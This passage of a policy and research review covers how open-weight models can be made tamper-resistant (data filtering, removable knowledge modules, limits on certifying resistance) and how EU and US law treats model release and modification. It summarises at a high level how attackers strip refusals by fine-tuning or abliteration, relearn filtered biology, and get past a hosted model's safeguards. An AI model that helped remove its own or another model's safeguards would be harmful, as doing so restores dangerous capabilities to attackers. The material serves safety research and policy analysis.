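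Filtering also seems to do little about behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic and generally harmful text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, so a filter can find most of its sources. A willingness to insult people or go along with a bad request doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and a model may even need some examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

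### Half the biology in gpt-oss

OpenAI also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data, but the results were disappointing. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

To see what the filtering had achieved, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that had not had the same filtering. The two scored about the same on general tests, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology. They trained both models on the same data to stop refusing, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

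They saw one mildly encouraging implication. If having twice as much biology data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

This result is compatible with Deep Ignorance, because halving a dataset is a weak intervention. Suppose a fact appears in $k$ documents and the developer removes a share $f$ of them at random. The chance that every copy disappears is

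$$P = f^{\,k}$$

When a fact appears in $k = 5$ documents, deleting half the data at random removes every copy only 3% of the time, while a filter that catches 95% of the documents does so 77% of the time. Real documents aren't independent, and a model may need to see a fact more than once to learn it. Even so, a developer who wants to keep a model ignorant of a subject has to remove nearly everything about it.

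The two projects also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models' knowledge of facts, while several of OpenAI's tests measured how well a much larger model could solve laboratory problems. Models may be able to reason past some gaps in their knowledge, which would make filtering less useful as they improve, but neither experiment settles this.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

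Filtering takes knowledge away from everybody, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but training a leading model several times would be extremely expensive.

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) is a method intended to produce several models from one training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a model with advanced virology knowledge and everyone else the same model without that knowledge. They developed GRAM at AE Studio, an American software company, in collaboration with Anthropic, and published it in July.

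Before training starts, the developer adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the next token. The software then updates the two differently:

$$w_{\text{vir}} \leftarrow w_{\text{vir}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{vir}}}, \qquad w_{\text{gen}} \leftarrow w_{\text{gen}} - m\,\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{gen}}}$$

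Here $m$ is 0 in some steps and 1 in the others. When $m$ is 0, the general weights are frozen and only the module can learn from the virology text. The developer can control how completely the subject ends up in the module by changing how often $m$ is 0.

When the model trains on ordinary text, the software occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model's general ability stays about the same whichever modules are present later. Deleting a module after training removes most of what the model learned about that module's subject.

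To measure how much is gone, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio. They train a baseline model on all the data and record its loss throughout. If another model has loss $L$ on virology, they find the point $t(L)$ at which the baseline had the same loss and divide by the length $T$ of the baseline's whole training run:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{t(L)}{T}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good at virology as the fully trained baseline, and a ratio of 0.2 means it is as good as the baseline was a fifth of the way through training.

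Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM by training a tiny model on two million synthetic children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics, such as aliens. They gave each of four topics its own module. When they deleted a topic's module, the model predicted stories on that topic almost exactly as badly as a model that had never been trained on them.

They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the data. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as filtering the subjects out of the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing subjects, those made with GRAM or filtering remained strongly resistant to relearning them. A model that had learned everything and then unlearned the sensitive subjects regained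 almost all of what it had lost.

In a third experiment, they trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM kept pace with filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on virology when their virology module was removed, and they recovered less of that ability under fine-tuning. But the compute ratio is relative to a baseline that also improves with size. A developer who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon needs an absolute measure, and in absolute terms a larger model without its virology module was still better at virology than a smaller one without it.

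Each module can be present or absent, so one training run with four modules gives $2^4 = 16$ possible models, while filtering would need a separate run for each. With all four modules switched on, virology performance matched that of the model with only the virology module, so the modules don't seem to interfere with each other.

A simpler approach, which trains a filtered model and then adds a small set of extra weights for each sensitive subject, came close to GRAM in most of these tests. Its performance dropped when several sets were active together. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing, which matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens accurately. When half the data had no labels, GRAM removed the sensitive subjects more thoroughly than filtering did. The filter kept unlabelled virology in the training data as ordinary text, while GRAM left all its modules on for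 unlabelled text, and the relevant module learned the most from it.

GRAM builds on several earlier methods, including selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025. They too had found that confining a subject could work better than filtering when labels were scarce.

Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. The researchers haven't yet worked out how to turn a model trained this way into an assistant. This is a large gap because later training on conversations could blur the separation between the modules and the rest of the model.

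If GRAM works on larger models, a developer could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and offer the complete model as a hosted service to approved customers. The developer would then need to protect the modules from theft. Limiting how fast data can leave its machines would protect the modules less well than the whole model, because they are small by comparison.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar to filtering on one of the most capable open-weight models, but only in the later stages of training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that as Moonshot trained K3 further to produce K3.1 Pro, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security material in its mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and the final rounds of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed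 the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot did not report removing any of K3's original pretraining data. K3.1 Pro therefore started with all of K3's hacking knowledge, and the company could only limit what further training added.

To measure the effect, Moonshot used its own test, built on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the target. The company also tested a version of K3.1 Pro that it had trained without removing the material. Constantin reports the results alongside those for two other open-weight models.

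| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Most of the rest probably came from the model getting better at programming in general, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary software work, so a developer can't remove it as cleanly as facts about virology.

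The scores are useful mainly for comparing these models with each other. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but it never took full control of a target in CAISI's test of attacks on a browser engine. Its 32% score on that test evidently came from completing earlier steps. Moonshot's tasks are therefore probably easier, perhaps because of the hints.

Maier also says the principle behind the release is that Moonshot's open weights shouldn't advance the most dangerous hacking abilities available anywhere. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. It argues that abilities should spread gradually and that open models help defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

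Few developers have stated such a clear rule or published a comparison with and without removal. But the rule is relative to hosted models, so if they become much better at hacking, an open model can too and still comply. Maier notes that outsiders can't check the comparison with hosted models because it depends on Moonshot's internal test.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, is the best outside evidence since the weights came out on November 4. AISI had the two models attack three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a hosted model that Anthropic released in June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model, and AISI thinks the lag between open and hosted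 models is still roughly the four to seven months it estimated in July.

One simulated network represents a small company that follows basic security advice, with antivirus software on every machine. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on this network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts the cost at about $42 per successful attempt. AISI tested K3.1 Pro as released, through Moonshot's hosted service, but switched off Mythos 5's safeguards.

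These results are consistent with Moonshot's claim to be at least three months behind. They also show how dangerous a model can remain after its developer has removed security material from its later training. AISI couldn't measure the effect of the removal because Moonshot hasn't published the version trained with that material.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how much fine-tuning would restore the missing skill. It might not take much, because software can check automatically whether an attack on a program worked, so an attacker could use reinforcement learning and would need fewer expert documents than for virology. But when OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, the model improved little. An attacker might reasonably decide that the 81% version is good enough.

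### Why missing information doesn't guarantee resistance

Even if a developer could prove that a model contained no information about the documents the developer had filtered out, the model would not necessarily be slow to learn the subject. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, published in October.

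They measure information by mutual information, $I(D;\Theta)$, which is how much the weights $\Theta$ reveal about the excluded documents $D$. It is zero if the weights would have been the same whatever those documents contained. They measure resistance in training steps, as the RepNoise paper did, and write $\tau$ for the number an attacker needs. A certificate based on information alone would be a formula $B$ that guarantees

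$$B(I) \le \tau$$

for every model in some class. A useful certificate would promise a large number of steps when the information is zero.

A model with a single weight is enough to show that it can't. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the right answer is $x$ itself, and the model answers $ax$. The developer never trains it on this task, so it releases the model with $a = 0$. The model answers 0 every time and contains no information about the task. Because $x^2 = 1$, the loss is

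$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

At $a = 0$ the slope is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1 and the model answers perfectly. A certificate could therefore guarantee at most one step for zero information.

Real models are far more complicated, but they can have the same weakness. The toy model learns at once because its input already contains what it needs. Similarly, a language model trained on ordinary biology might already have most of what it needs to learn the dangerous part, even if its developer filtered all the dangerous material out of the training data.

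A second example has two weights, and the model outputs $abx$. A release with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ and a release with $a = 0$ and $b = 0$ both output 0 every time. Neither contains any information about the task. The slopes of the loss are $b(ab-1)$ for $a$ and $a(ab-1)$ for $b$. In the first release the slope for $a$ is −1, so the model again learns the task in one step. In the second both slopes are zero, so this kind of training never changes the model.

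Much the same is true of large language models, since different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers but respond differently to training. An attacker who can easily convert one set into another will choose the set that learns fastest, so a certificate has to hold for that set.

The order of the training data can matter too. Rosati and colleagues trained a small model on a fixed amount of material about a target task, placed at different points among other data. The model tended to relearn the task faster when the material had come later. Two developers could therefore train on the same documents in different orders and end up with models that differ in how quickly they relearn a task.

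The proof assumes that the attacker fine-tunes the model with a specified method, and it counts training steps but not the work of converting the weights beforehand. It also defines information narrowly, so a model can reveal nothing about a particular set of excluded documents and still contain a good deal of information about their subject from other sources. Rosati and colleagues say that they have shown a limit on what information alone can certify, and that filtering may still be useful. A certificate would need to cover how the model behaves while someone is training it.

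Rosati and colleagues also retested two of the Deep Ignorance models, but their claims here are stronger than their evidence. They made a quick change to the filtered model's weights that left its answers the same but altered how it responded to training. They then trained both this model and the unfiltered one on about 1,200 quiz questions on dangerous biology. After training, the filtered model answered 69.3% of those training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. They conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once an attacker takes such changes into account.

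But a model can get training questions right by memorising them. On questions that neither model had trained on, the filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. Without the change, the filtered model had scored 45%, so the change removed much of its apparent resistance. With only 100 of these questions and three runs of each test, the remaining six-point gap is uncertain.

The comparison also wasn't quite even, because Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model's learning but never tried to speed up the unfiltered model's, although they showed they could slow it down. Their attack also ran for 293 steps, compared with about 10,000 in the original attacks, and used quiz questions instead of scientific text. A longer test on scientific text, with both models set up to learn as fast as possible, would show much more clearly how well filtering works. EleutherAI has published the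 models needed for this test.

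## How existing law classifies the safety of open models

The main European and American laws on advanced AI mostly regulate the developer's conduct, and publishing the weights often brings a developer under them. A few rules concern the product itself. Knowing what triggers a law's duties helps to classify it. The trigger may be the file, its release, the developer's size or someone's modification of the model.

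### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The rules for models apply to a company that places one on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company can do this by opening a paid service or by first uploading the model to a public repository for download. The company need not charge for the model or have an office in Europe, but it must supply the model in the course of a commercial activity. When a company uploads its model to a site like Hugging Face, the company rather than the site is the "provider", the Act's term for whoever bears the duties.

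The Commission enforces this part of the Act, and the guidelines show how it intends to do so. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must follow process rules that require it to document how it developed and tested the model, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

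The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. An inspector with only the file couldn't verify most of this work. Measures to reduce risk are a partial exception, since refusal training and data filtering leave traces in the weights.

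Although release brings a provider under the Act, some duties start earlier. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with pretraining. It expects the developer to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, which can be before training ends. A developer can't avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, but it can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This suits open-weight models because users may soon remove their refusals.

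Further training by the same company counts as part of the original model's lifecycle, so on this reading K3.1 Pro is the same model as K3. If that model is in the systemic-risk category, Moonshot has to keep assessing and reducing its risks, even though it can no longer change the copies of K3 that people already have.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own tests, require a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would work on a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it could do little more than get the official download taken down.

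### The open-source exemption

The EU AI Act exempts some developers of open models from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. They all still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because publishing the weights reveals little about the data.

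To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. It may include narrow safety restrictions, but the European Commission lists several disqualifying terms, such as a ban on commercial use or a requirement for an extra licence above a certain number of users.

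Kimi K3 would probably fail this test, because its licence requires large businesses that sell access to models to enter a separate agreement. A model can therefore be open-weight without being open-source under the Act.

The exemption never covers models with systemic risk, so providers of the most capable open-weight models formally have the same duties as providers of the most capable hosted ones. But providers of open-weight models have to do nearly all their risk reduction before release.

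### The one-third line

Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider, but the European Commission reserves this for changes that significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

Suppose someone removes the refusals from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the original training took about

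$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) = 7.2\times10^{23}$$

operations, and a third of that is $2.4\times10^{23}$. An attack of 500 steps, with 64 examples of 500 tokens in each step, uses 16 million tokens. It takes about

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (1.6\times10^{7}) \approx 7.7\times10^{17}$$

operations, which is about 300,000 times too few to make the attacker a provider. The number of weights cancels out when the two figures are compared. To reach the line, the attacker would need to train on a third as many tokens as Meta did, or about five trillion.

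Restoring knowledge that a developer filtered out takes more training, but still far less than the threshold. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, attackers used about 300 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion, or about 1/600 of the threshold. Abliteration involves no training, so it counts as zero on this measure.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations. Reaching it would take about 2.3 million processor-hours and $7 million on rented processors that each perform $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second and cost $3 an hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined for its gpt-oss test, with a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, might well stay below the threshold.

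The European Commission designed the threshold to spare ordinary businesses, not to catch people who remove safeguards. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own documents, for example, shouldn't have to assess the risk of biological weapons. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the threshold today, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more computing power.

Since the one-third line is only an indication, the European Commission could treat a modification that used little compute as significant because it changed the model's systemic risk. This seems unlikely, because the Commission's FAQ describes the line as the specific condition for becoming a provider. An anonymous hobbyist who shares an altered copy may also be outside the Act because hobbies aren't commercial activity.

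Responsibility for tampering that takes little compute therefore stays mostly with the original developer. One reason the European Commission gives for putting duties on modifiers above the threshold is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, and the removal of refusals is among the most predictable changes to an open-weight model.

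### What the Code of Practice asks of open developers

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't follow it have to explain how they comply by other means.

The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to protect the weights of systemic-risk models against outside criminals, disloyal insiders and other expected attackers. This commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so for an open-weight model it ends at release. It also exempts any model less capable than some model with public weights, because a thief would gain little from stealing it, though a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, developers of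 weaker hosted models may have gained this exemption.

A separate measure on tampering requires signatories to choose safeguards that are robust enough under attacks such as fine-tuning. They must also consider how they plan to distribute the model. The Code suggests filtering training data, training the model to refuse, and screening requests and answers. A developer that publishes the weights can't rely on screening, so it must judge whether the remaining safeguards are enough. Signatories may release a model only if they find its risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance.

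This is a process rule that requires the developer to assess the product by considering whether the file's safeguards will hold up against attack. The Code doesn't specify how many training steps or how large a budget they must withstand. Outsiders have quickly broken both refusal training and the defences added to finished models, so a serious test will usually show that the safeguards don't hold up for long. The developer then has to argue that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or that it isn't capable enough to do much harm even without refusals.

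### The 2026 bans on sexual abuse material

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it and delay some of its rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment didn't roll back anything already in force. It also banned AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

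According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable, adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include data cleaning, refusal training and filters. They must demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, taking into account "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification".

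This is close to a legal standard of tamper resistance, because it describes the attacks that a safeguard has to survive. Those attacks clearly include a reworded request. Thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning probably count as significant technical modification. Abliteration might or might not count, since it changes the weights but takes little effort with existing tools. The preamble sets no threshold for how much work is significant, so courts or regulators will have to decide.

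If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for how it distributed the system. The preamble mentions open-source releases as an example. For an open-weight model, publishing a corrected version might be enough.

The bans apply to systems, and under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, weights without an interface are only part of a system. A developer that publishes only weights could therefore argue that the duty falls on whoever adds the interface. This possible gap matters because modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material. But anyone who adapts such a model for that purpose and supplies it as a working system has made a system intended to produce the material, whatever safeguards the original model had.

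### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies once a product has harmed someone. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether downloaded or used online. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property other than property used only for work, and the loss of data that was never used for work.

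A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Liability under this rule depends on the product's safety, so a developer can be liable even if it followed every recommended procedure, and carelessness alone doesn't make it liable.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research could probably rely on this exclusion. Moonshot would find that much harder, because it sells access to its open model and wants an agreement with large businesses that resell it. If a company builds non-commercial open-source software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that software, and the volunteers who wrote it are not.

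Lawyers could dispute whether a file of weights alone is software. According to the Directive's preamble, information isn't a product, and neither is the content of an e-book or mere source code. Weights seem closer to a program than to an e-book, because a computer needs them to produce answers and nobody reads them. A finished product that contains the model is covered either way.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it placed the product on the market, unless the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Under the Directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. Someone injured by an altered model could argue that a licence allowing anyone to modify it is consent. The developer would reply that general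 permission isn't consent to a particular harmful change. The developer's argument seems stronger, but the Directive's wording doesn't rule out the injured person's.

Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then makes it available becomes its manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a hazard or makes one worse. The Directive has no computing threshold like the one in the AI Act guidelines, so a $20 attack could qualify as a substantial modification.

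A developer that runs a worst-case fine-tuning test has foreseen that people will remove the model's refusals. Someone who removes them might then argue that the modification wasn't substantial because the developer had foreseen it. A court might well reject this argument, since otherwise careful testing would protect the people who undo the developer's work.

The original developer could still be liable if its file was defective, even when someone else's act contributed to the harm. A claimant might say that a model whose refusals anyone can remove in an hour isn't as safe as the public may expect. The developer could answer that nobody knows how to train refusals that last. The Directive allows a defence based on the limits of scientific knowledge, though member states can restrict it. That defence would be weaker if the harm involved virology knowledge, which developers can filter out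 of training data with some success.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including their own later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not cover a person who alters an existing model using little computing power, because it applies only to developers who exceed the threshold themselves.

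SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to someone else for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Both publishing the weights and selling access to a hosted model fit this definition. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it deploys the model. A large developer must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say to what extent it used outside evaluators.

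California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. The framework must cover the security of *unreleased* weights, so this duty ends once the weights are published, as it does under the EU's Code. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These are all process rules, most of them about disclosure. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models or forbid the release of dangerous ones.

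New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it follows California's approach and relies on published frameworks and reports. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have worked partly as a product rule, because it depended on what the model could do after release.

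California had already tried to address modified copies in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model with at least $3\times10^{25}$ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. The compute threshold for fine-tuning was 30% of the bill's main threshold, close to the fraction the Commission later chose, but it was a fixed number rather than a share of the original model's training compute.

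Below that line, the altered copy would have remained a "derivative" of the original model. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing or enabling critical harm. It would also have had to be able to shut the model down, though the final version of the bill limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled. Supporters of open models feared that the duty of care would make release too risky, since a developer can't supervise strangers. In his veto, Newsom objected instead that the bill regulated the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

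SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for the risk from cheap tampering more explicitly than current law does. The AI Act only implies a similar responsibility, through its duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and SB 53 mostly requires the developer to disclose how it handles such risks.

### Export control before and after publication

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

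The government acted after someone, reportedly at Amazon, found a way past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

Two weeks later, Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the department had allowed selected companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. A June 30 letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by July 1, according to Bove (2026).

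The legal basis for the order was doubtful because Fable is a hosted model, so its users see its answers but never its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign national, and that the department decided in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

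The government's best reply is probably that a customer could distill the model and so gain some of its abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that skilled engineers can likewise partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country still excludes that version. Rozenshtein thought the order's legal framework plausible on its face, since some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it.

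The weights fit export law much better, at least until the developer publishes them. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, export rules don't apply to software that is publicly available without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. If Anthropic had posted Fable's weights before the letter arrived, they would apparently have been outside these rules. The government could thus interrupt access to a model that Anthropic could switch off, but the export rules don't cover published weights, which nobody can recall.

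An earlier regulation, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, made the same choice. It placed export controls only on the weights of what Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) calls "certain advanced closed-weight AI models". Reddie attributes the omission of open-weight models to the fact that a file can't practically be contained once it is published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November and noted that the government had never enforced it.

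The same November regulation restricts remote use of advanced chips by companies from a group of countries that includes China. This targets the computing power a developer needs to train its next model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help with open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chip controls can slow a foreign developer, but they don't make the models it releases any safer.

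The rule on published software has exceptions. Some encryption software remains controlled after publication, and so do files that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun. The gun files closely resemble open weights, because anyone with a copy can produce something dangerous without further help from the author. Regulators could write a similar exception for weights. This would let them punish an American developer for posting a file, but it wouldn't retrieve copies people already have or bind a developer in China.

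So far the American government seems to prefer leaving open models alone. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models but didn't plan to publish it. The framework apparently doesn't cover open-weight models.

Export control governs who may receive a technology, so it doesn't fit well as either a product rule or a process rule. A danger in the product may still prompt the government to act, as it did in June.

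### Weights as speech

Another view is that publishing weights is speech, like publishing a book. If so, the First Amendment would limit what the government could demand, and American law might not treat release as a sale or a step in production.

This argument also arose over encryption in the 1990s, when the United States used export rules to stop people publishing encryption programs online. Peter Junger, a law professor, sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers also exchange and study weights. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export exception for published software reflects First Amendment values. In a lawsuit over the June order, the company Legion Legaltech argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from a different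 set of economic sanctions.

The main objection is that nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code, so they communicate almost nothing until a computer runs them. The government can also regulate code that is protected as speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but allowed the government to restrict it because of what it did. Weights are at least as functional as that program, so the same reasoning would probably leave the government considerable room to regulate them.

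Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections even so. When American governments require permission to speak, courts generally expect clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. The June order was a confidential letter that stated no standard for getting a licence, so it would have done badly by these measures.

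If courts accepted the argument, a ban on publishing weights above some level of danger would be the hardest rule to defend, because it would stop speech before it happened. A rule on protecting weights from theft before release would be easier to defend, since it wouldn't prevent publication. Free-speech protection could therefore push American law further towards process rules, although companies can also challenge a duty to publish safety reports as compelled speech. The argument is much weaker against product liability in Europe because the First Amendment doesn't apply there, even if the Directive's exclusion of information rests on a similar distinction between ideas and things.

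### Trigger, duty and class

| Law | What triggers it | What it requires | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market, including by free upload | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; less for qualifying open-source models | Process rule |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Placing on the market, plus training above $10^{25}$ operations or designation by the Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security, with no open-source exemption | Process rule; some measures leave a trace in the file |
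| EU AI Act, downstream modifiers | A significant change, indicated by more than a third of the original training compute | A provider's duties, with documentation limited to the modification | Process rule |
| EU bans on sexual abuse material (2026) | Supplying an AI system intended for it, or one that can foreseeably produce it and lacks adequate safeguards | Safeguards that work and survive easy circumvention; correction of known misuse | Mainly a product rule |
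| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from a defective product; a modifier becomes a manufacturer after a substantial change | Compensation | Product rule |
| California SB 53 | The developer's computing power, revenue and deployment of a model | Published framework and reports, incident reports, security for unreleased weights | Process rule |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Process rule |
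| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Training compute and cost | Reasonable care over the model and its modified copies; ability to shut down copies the developer controls | Process rule, with a standard that depended on the product |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026, withdrawn) | Access by a foreign national to a named model | An export licence | Neither; it governed who could have access |
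| US export exception for published software | Publication without restrictions on passing the software on | Nothing, apart from exceptions such as some encryption and gun files | Neither; it removes the file from export control |

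## Product attribute or developer obligation: the arguments

Most rules on advanced AI regulate how developers behave. There is a good case for setting a standard for the file instead, because people use the file itself and the developer can't control it after release. There is also a good case for keeping the duties on developers, because anyone can change the file and nobody knows how to prevent that. Several proposals fall between these two approaches.

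### The case for a standard on the file

One argument for treating safety as a property of the file is that a developer can't monitor users, filter their requests or withdraw the model after release, so its main remaining influence on harm is what it put into the file. On this view, a regulator should care about what people can make the file do, which testers can measure without knowing how the developer made it. Each of these claims can be disputed.

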